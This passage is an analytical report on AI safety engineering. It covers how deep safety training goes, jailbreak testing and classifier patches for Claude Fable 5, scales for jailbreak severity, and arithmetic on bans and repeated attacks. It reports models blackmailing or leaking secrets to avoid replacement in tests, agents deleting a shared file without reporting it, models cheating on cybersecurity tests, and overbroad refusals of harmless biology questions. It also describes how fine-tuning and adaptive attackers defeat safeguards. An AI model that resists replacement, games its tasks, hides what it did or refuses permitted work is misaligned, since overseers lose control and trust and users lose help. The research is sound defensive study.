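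The stronger argument against him comes from training. Guo and colleagues reduced human attackers' success by about two-thirds without changing the model's architecture. A defender may not need a perfect model if attacks become rare and failed attempts are easy to notice. Microsoft's undated post *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* rejects this as a basis for security and, like David C, advises designers to plan for successful attacks.

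A test could settle much of the dispute. A developer would freeze a trained model and let well-funded attackers who know its training method work on it for months, using automated tools and choosing any target, including biased reviews. If their success rate stayed near zero however much effort they spent, David C would be wrong in practice, even without a mathematical guarantee. Guo and colleagues ran a small version of this test by training a model to attack GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker kept improving.

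Guaranteeing that a model separates instructions from data would require something like an architecture with a proof that text in the data channel cannot change which instructions the model follows. Repeated failures do not prove that no such architecture exists. To be useful in practice, CaMeL and similar systems must let ordinary developers, writing their own policies, build agents that resist adaptive attackers and still finish nearly as many tasks as unprotected agents.

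## Does safety training go deep enough to last?

CaMeL's rules hold whatever the model inside it has learned, because ordinary software enforces them. A refusal, by contrast, depends on the model's weights, and therefore on how thoroughly post-training changed them. Post-training may change the model's dispositions, or it may only cover the dispositions from pretraining with a thin layer of good behaviour, which an unusual prompt or a little more training can break through.

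Researchers have tested how far into an answer safety training has an effect, whether good behaviour survives later training, and whether it extends to situations the training did not cover. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

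Much of the models' safety came from those openings. The Llama base model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore produce a good score by teaching a model little more than how to begin an answer.

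To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues gave the chat and base models the same harmful answer, one token at a time, and compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to token w, q(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the predictions agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

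The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, but this is no longer enough if something else supplies the opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

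Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama model on 256 deliberately unnatural examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The attack's success rate fell from 42% to 3% with five supplied tokens, and from 57% to under 5% with 40, with little loss of general usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages, which nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. The safety training was therefore shallow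 at least partly because of its examples, a fault that post-training could correct.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even in models with shallow safety training, the internal state still distinguishes harmful from harmless content deep into an answer. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model may therefore detect that a text is harmful and keep writing it, in which case the weak part is the link between detecting harm and stopping.

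A refusal that reaches further into an answer will not necessarily last longer. More training can still undo the refusals of an open-weight model, including the one that Qi and colleagues improved. Users of a closed model cannot change its weights directly, but later training for another purpose can weaken its refusals by accident. For example, training the Llama chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. A version that limited how much the training could change the model's output, mainly in the first five tokens of an answer, raised the rate to only 3.2%.

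### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for this fragility, which they call *elasticity*. They treat a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining dataset of size N₁ and a much smaller safety dataset of size N₂, and then receives a little further training on something else. Its fit to both datasets gets worse. Their theorem says that the two losses of fit, Δ₁ and Δ₂, are roughly in inverse proportion to size:

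N₁ × Δ₁ ≈ N₂ × Δ₂

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

They tested the idea on models with up to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, they saved successive snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and the reverse. Imitating earlier snapshots was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (a training loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721). In another, they trained models to write positive film reviews, then trained them on a few negative ones. The models with more positive training lost their positivity faster at first. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more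 pretraining.

The experiments fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. A model that has moved further from the negative reviews also has more to correct when it is trained on them, so it might change quickly even without any tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, whereas developers train on one after another and the most recent may have more influence. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that one of their assumptions about the data needs empirical study, and that they have not tested elasticity across the whole course of training.

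A later experiment is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that the larger dataset wins. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model is trained on more documents. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model at around 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

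Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit cut how often the model followed the charter to 13%. In the reverse experiment, the model was midtrained on profit, and 164 examples favouring the charter cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The first result was therefore not simply a return to a preference for profit from pretraining. A few clear and recent examples outweighed a much larger body of earlier text. The model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

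### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If added behaviour is so easy to override, it may be safer to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

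They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 updates to their weights on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred updates. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but it gave the filtered models no new knowledge of the filtered subject.

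Filtered models still did well on the same kind of question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, which is a reason to use both defences, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied passages. The researchers also tried to lower the filtered models' test scores by adding false documents about the subject, but this often raised the scores.

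The results come from small models, tested with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues add that 300 million tokens is not much training, and that an attacker who can do that much could probably do more. They expect attackers to find it harder to get good training data than to train for longer. Even so, these results are the best evidence that an early intervention can last much longer than a late one.

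### Shaping behaviour before post-training

Filtering has a weaker record with behaviours, such as refusing, lying and seeking power, than with facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered 600 billion tokens, rewrote harmful web text in a safer context, and added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of one of these models, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

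One explanation, suggested by O'Brien and colleagues, is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A willingness to help with anything requires no particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any text. A model may even need some knowledge of harmful behaviour to avoid it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues that models can learn unsafe behaviour from text that looks harmless. It proposes inserting short comments about safety between the sentences of the pretraining text. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks by further training.

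The text about AI in a model's training data also affects its behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in that text. The first was trained on an ordinary mix of data, and the second on the same mix with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below, but not those in the second.

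| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Guessing would produce bad choices 50% of the time, so the model trained on the ordinary mix had no strong leaning towards them, but a rate of 6% in situations the documents didn't cover is still a real change. The improvement persisted after all four models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

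The documents worked almost as well when they were added only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Adding them late makes the method cheaper, but the result weakens the idea that safety has to be built in from the start. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and the benefit did not extend to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

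### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

The best case that post-training can go deep comes from Anthropic's attempt to correct a failure of its own models. Anthropic's earlier *Agentic misalignment* described tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional offices, sometimes blackmailed an employee or leaked secrets to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When given tools and placed in a dramatic situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training had partly attached to Claude as a character, which the model could stop playing.

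The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the tests. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient dataset, which was less like the tests, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this did as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a wider assessment.

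Learning to give advice in a chat therefore changed how the model acted as an agent with tools, which memorised refusals would not explain. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning and continued to grow. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it never conflicted with what the model had been taught.

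In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used a toy example to isolate the effect of reasons. They gave two copies of a model different documents explaining the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. After identical fine-tuning on the cheeses alone, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. In the office tests, the method reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, the second of these 32-billion-parameter models did about as well without the extra documents.

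Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found similar transfer with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model beat a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 outside tests. When the 5% came only from health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

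These results show how widely good behaviour generalises, but behaviour that generalises widely can still be easy to remove. Tests also don't cover every situation. Anthropic's models made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but the company later reported agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated workplaces.

### When later training rewards the opposite

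In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, examples and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. To test how well this character training held up, they then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests presented in a particular disguise. They did the same to a copy without the character training.

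| Training against the rules | Original model, harmful answers | Character-trained models, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 82% | 60% |
| At the end | About the same for both | About the same for both |

The character slowed the change but did not prevent it. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so the resistance did not come from that rule. Constitutions that gave reasons for their rules did no better than a bare list. This does not contradict Li and colleagues, who tested how far the effect of giving reasons spreads, not how well it lasts when later training rewards the opposite.

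The character training had a lasting but unwelcome effect. The trained models still had their rules but had learned to reason around them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

Gentler training can also weaken good behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), harmless further training moved two models from Li and colleagues back towards the base model's rate of misbehaviour, although the one with midtraining kept more of its good behaviour. The result comes from a single run. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the opposite order, in which models that had learned bad behaviour were then trained on good examples. They improved on standard tests, but the bad behaviour came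 back when the prompt resembled the coding tasks on which they had learned it. Both results are consistent with training that adds only a thin layer of new behaviour over the old.

### How far early safety resembles Rust

Android's developers got lasting protection by writing new code in Rust while leaving most of the old code alone. Filtering pretraining data resembles this approach more than patching does, because it prevents a fault instead of covering it. The filtered models resisted further training, as this comparison would suggest.

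But Rust's compiler checks each piece of code against exact rules, and Android's programmers could replace one component without changing the others. A model's knowledge of viruses is spread across weights that it also uses for medicine and ordinary biology, so developers can't build new parts safely and let the unsafe part age. Even if a filter removes a fact from the training data, the model may infer it from facts that remain. To apply a stronger filter, developers have to retrain the model from the beginning, or at least from a point before it was trained on the material.

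The threat also differs, because Rust is meant to protect a program from hostile input, not from someone who rewrites the source code. People who download an open-weight model can alter the model in a similar way, and they can also paste the missing knowledge into a prompt. The comparison hardly works for behaviour, because safe code needs no examples of memory errors, whereas the most successful documents in the study by Tice and colleagues often described an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it.

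### An experiment that could settle it

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies bad traits in AI models and says nobody has established whether training removes them or only suppresses them. The same question is open for safety training, and good test scores cannot settle it, because a model that has lost a trait and one that only suppresses it may give the same answers on every test.

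The speed at which a model relearns bad behaviour could distinguish deep safety training from shallow. A developer would train several versions of one large model. The first would get ordinary examples of good behaviour, the second would get examples with reasons, and the third would get documents about good behaviour during pretraining, followed by ordinary examples. A fourth version would never have learned the bad behaviour, which is easiest to arrange if the developer invents the behaviour and keeps it out of that version's pretraining data. Once all the versions did equally well on the usual tests, the developer would give each the same further training in increasing amounts, some of it harmless and some rewarding the bad behaviour, and record how much it took to bring the behaviour back in familiar situations and in new ones.

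If a safety-trained model needed as much training to pick up the behaviour as a model that had never had it, safety training had removed the disposition. If it needed only a small fraction as much, the disposition had been there all along. The useful result is the amount of training needed, since enough training will change any model. Varying the size of the safety dataset would also test Ji and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that the effect of a dataset ten times as large should wear away about a tenth as fast.

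Khursheed and colleagues have run part of this experiment, but only on one fairly small model that OpenAI had already trained for safety. They did not test versions with different pretraining, which are expensive to produce. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours on high-end Nvidia hardware, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

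## How patches to deployed models have fared

Nobody has run the full version of that experiment, and developers release models without waiting for it. They repair a model while people are using it, either by training it further or by changing the filters around it. Schell thought a similar routine was futile in the 1970s. Whether it is as futile for models depends on how much work each repair adds for attackers and how much it burdens everyone else.

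### Repairing the model by further training

In Microsoft's break-fix cycle, a red team attacks a model and developers repair its weights by retraining it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe an ordinary software repair to a product that used AI to process videos. The product relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and a specially made file could give an attacker access to the service's internal resources. The developers installed a secure version and isolated it from the network. That repair can be confirmed by checking the version number and the network settings.

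A repair to a model has no such check. One refusal after retraining does not show how often the same prompt would still work, so the red team has to repeat each attack many times and in many variations. Microsoft built PyRIT to automate much of this, though specialists still have to judge answers in fields such as medicine.

Other improvements to a model can also undermine a safety patch. The larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may make it easier to jailbreak.

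### Safeguard classifiers and adaptive tests

Developers also repair the safeguard classifiers around a model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025 by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system designed mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and developers train two classifiers on them. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, developers change the list, generate new examples and train the classifiers again.

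On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

As with the instruction hierarchy, testing against a fixed set of attacks gives weaker evidence than an *adaptive evaluation*, in which attackers keep revising their methods. Anthropic held one in February 2025, when it invited the public to get forbidden answers to eight questions. In a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats a safeguard across most of what it is meant to stop. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of 12 other published defences also failed against adaptive attackers.

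Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. It judges the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless when read without the request. A check on the model's internal activity that needs little computing screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. This took about a fortieth of the computing that the team's earlier whole-exchange classifier needed, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. These results come from a different test, so they cannot be compared with the earlier 4.4%, but the drop in false alarms and computing is clear.

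The best outside measurement of attackers' effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding them was taking longer. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes to find in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

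That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and it supports the Microsoft team's view that repeated repair makes attacks take more effort. But it compares only two models on one subject, and AISI found that protection varied greatly between models and kinds of request. Seven hours of expert work would also deter a curious user but not a well-funded group that wanted a weapon.

### Fable 5 is released, withdrawn and repaired

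On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Fable 5 uses the two-stage design from January. According to SC Media, a first check looks at the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then judges anything the first check flags.

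An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The user is told when this happens. Anthropic calls this a fallback, but unlike a TLS downgrade, which weakens protection, it leaves an attacker with a weaker model. It also makes mistaken blocks less annoying, since honest users still get an answer. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

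The evidence for the safeguards at launch was mixed. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. People paid to find new jailbreaks spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal one. AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing, which may be the most telling result, because a determined attacker would have more time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed success soon after the launch, though Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

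Amazon researchers then found a way past the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on Friday 12 June imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

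In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would practically stop new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

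There was still a reasonable case for caution. According to Anthropic, the model without its safeguards could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A bypass succeeded three days after release, and an official could not have known from that one case how much further the same method might go.

Later tests suggested that it had exposed few capabilities that weaker models lacked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself but reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

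Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive.

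Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This outside opinion is favourable, but it was reported by the company whose product they tested. The 99% figure measures how the new classifier did against the attack that prompted it, which is the test a patch is most likely to pass, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do against someone who set out to defeat it.

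### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because blocking only those classified as dangerous would let some dangerous ones through. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

| Kind of cybersecurity request | Example or description | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
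|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Ordinary programming | Allow it |
| In the safety margin | Probably harmless, with a small chance of harm | Block it |
| Ambiguous | Finding vulnerabilities, which defenders and attackers both do | Block it |
| Clearly harmful | Building a chain of exploits for an attack | Block it |

Because of the margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only requests that were blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak *minor*. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of them. Minor jailbreaks can also show the developer where a classifier is weak before anyone has used the weakness to do serious harm.

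Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. This is fair for finding vulnerabilities, which is ambiguous rather than dangerous in itself. It is harder to justify for the exploit code, and the best argument is that much weaker models could write it too.

Safeguards with a wide safety margin also block honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

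### Four criteria for the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute in June was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and nobody had an agreed way to measure that. Software engineers have had a common scale for vulnerabilities, CVSS, since 2005. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its first proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

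1. **Capability gain.** How much more can the user do than with tools that are already widely available, including weaker models?
2. **Breadth.** For how many different kinds of attack does the same technique work?
3. **Ease of weaponisation.** How much skill and how many tries does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
4. **Discoverability.** How easily can someone else find or obtain the technique?

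A higher score always means more danger. The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, since other models could do the same things without it, and probably low on breadth. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on the criteria in advance, they could at least have argued about the scores instead of about whether a narrow jailbreak mattered.

The first criterion compares a jailbreak with whatever else is available, so the same jailbreak counts as less severe each time another developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide which repair is most urgent, but a poor way to tell whether the total danger is rising.

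The criteria also do not specify what a developer must do at each level. Anthropic made a commitment only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to disable power grids or banks. It said it would start work on a defence for these as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme for researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks.

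### Fewer false alarms by Fable 5.2

Over the next five months Anthropic gave back much of what the wide margin had taken away.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in coding and debugging |
| 7 August | A rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
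| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The biology change shows how developers can repair a classifier without simply loosening it. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and trained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still caught harmful requests. After the change, Fable 5 could explain laboratory results and symptoms, and help doctors with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

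Those subjects are difficult because the same work can serve either purpose. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. No classifier can distinguish the intentions behind such requests if the wording is the same. Anthropic addresses this by offering Mythos with fewer restrictions to researchers it has vetted.

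Anthropic changed the rules as well as the classifier when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. In Amazon's report, the model had mostly found vulnerabilities. So part of the behaviour that had led to a worldwide suspension in June was permitted by September, and part of the 60% fall in interventions came from the rule change rather than from a more accurate classifier.

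In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider margin for the model's safeguards because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the safeguards, and nobody found a jailbreak of critical severity.

Anthropic then announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the figures for blocked requests come from early testing on three Anthropic products, and that the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. Multiplying the successive reductions suggests that Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did over the summer, and about 9% as many biology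 requests as Fable 5 did at launch. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured different products at different times and people may have stopped asking questions they expected the model to block.

A classifier that blocks fewer requests has not necessarily improved, since switching it off would reduce blocks the most. Verifying that robustness stayed the same requires adaptive attackers to test both versions with equal effort. Outsiders did at least some testing of Fable 5.1, but the public evidence comparing it with 5.2 is mainly Anthropic's own statements.

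Progress has not been steady across Anthropic's models either. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a researcher asked six models in September about a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. This was only one question, but it is an example of a false alarm that did not keep information from anyone, because anyone could get it from another model.

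### How much protection does a 99% block rate give?

Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of an attacker's tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that it blocks all of the first 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Memory tagging is weaker for the same reason when an attacker can keep guessing.

But real attempts are not independent. A classifier will usually classify the same request the same way, so someone who sends one blocked request 100 times may have little more than a 1% chance of getting through. A skilled attacker succeeds more often than the formula implies, because each block gives a clue about what to change. Fable's users learn when a classifier has blocked them, which is fair to honest customers but also gives attackers that clue. Once an attempt has succeeded, the attacker can reuse the method or share it, so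 the next success may take one attempt instead of 100.

Bans change the sum in the defender's favour. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *b* the chance that a blocked try gets the account banned. Each try then ends in success, in a ban, or in another try, and the chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With *p* at 1%, even a fairly small risk of a ban makes a large difference.

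| Chance that a blocked try leads to a ban | Chance of success before the ban | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 9% | 11 |
| 50% | 2% | About 50 |

The protection now depends on how hard it is to open another account. An attacker can open 11 accounts with little trouble if each needs only an email address, but if each needs a verified identity or a new payment card, opening them may take more money or effort than the attack is worth.

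False alarms limit how freely a developer can ban users. If one harmless session in twenty triggered a block and each block carried a 10% risk of a ban, an honest customer would have about a 39% chance of losing the account within 100 sessions. Automatic bans therefore work poorly with a wide safety margin. The developer has to look for patterns across many requests instead, which requires storing those requests.

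This is why Anthropic began storing all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone could use them on a large scale. Many companies do not want a supplier to hold their data, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer does any human review.

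### Who gets the update?

A company that hosts its own model can respond to a new jailbreak for all its users in weeks or less. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, all its users had the new classifier. By contrast, many mail servers still had the STARTTLS buffer fault ten years after Wietse Venema described it.

The same control has drawbacks. A bad update also reaches everyone at once, as programmers found when the July classifier began to flag their debugging. A government order to one company took the model away from all its users in an evening. Users also cannot always tell what has changed. To hinder the development of competing frontier models, Anthropic planned to launch Fable 5 with a safeguard that would make answers less effective without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced a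 silent intervention of this kind. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model, as with its other safeguards.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method closer to an ordinary software patch for models that customers run themselves. The developer trains 50 artificial tokens to go in front of every input, so that the old model answers more like a safer one. The patch adds 0.003% to the size of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and customers can install it without waiting for a new release. In tests on several small models, the patches reduced toxic and biased answers to nearly the level of the safer models, with little loss of fluency.

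This would help a company that wants its chatbot to behave, but it wouldn't stop a person who wants harmful answers, because that person can leave out the 50 tokens. People who patch a mail server or a phone are protecting their own data, so many of those who need an update will install it, even when updates are slow and voluntary. With an open-weight model, the person who would have to install a patch against misuse may be the one who intends the misuse.

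## Does the comparison hold without an attacker?

Some AI failures happen without an attacker. In one test, the security company Gray Swan asks an AI agent to free up space in storage that several programming teams share. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent freed the space, but not in a way its users would want. This is reward hacking, and it happened without a jailbreak or prompt injection.

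The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it gave five leading models cybersecurity tests with rules about what they could do. All five cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

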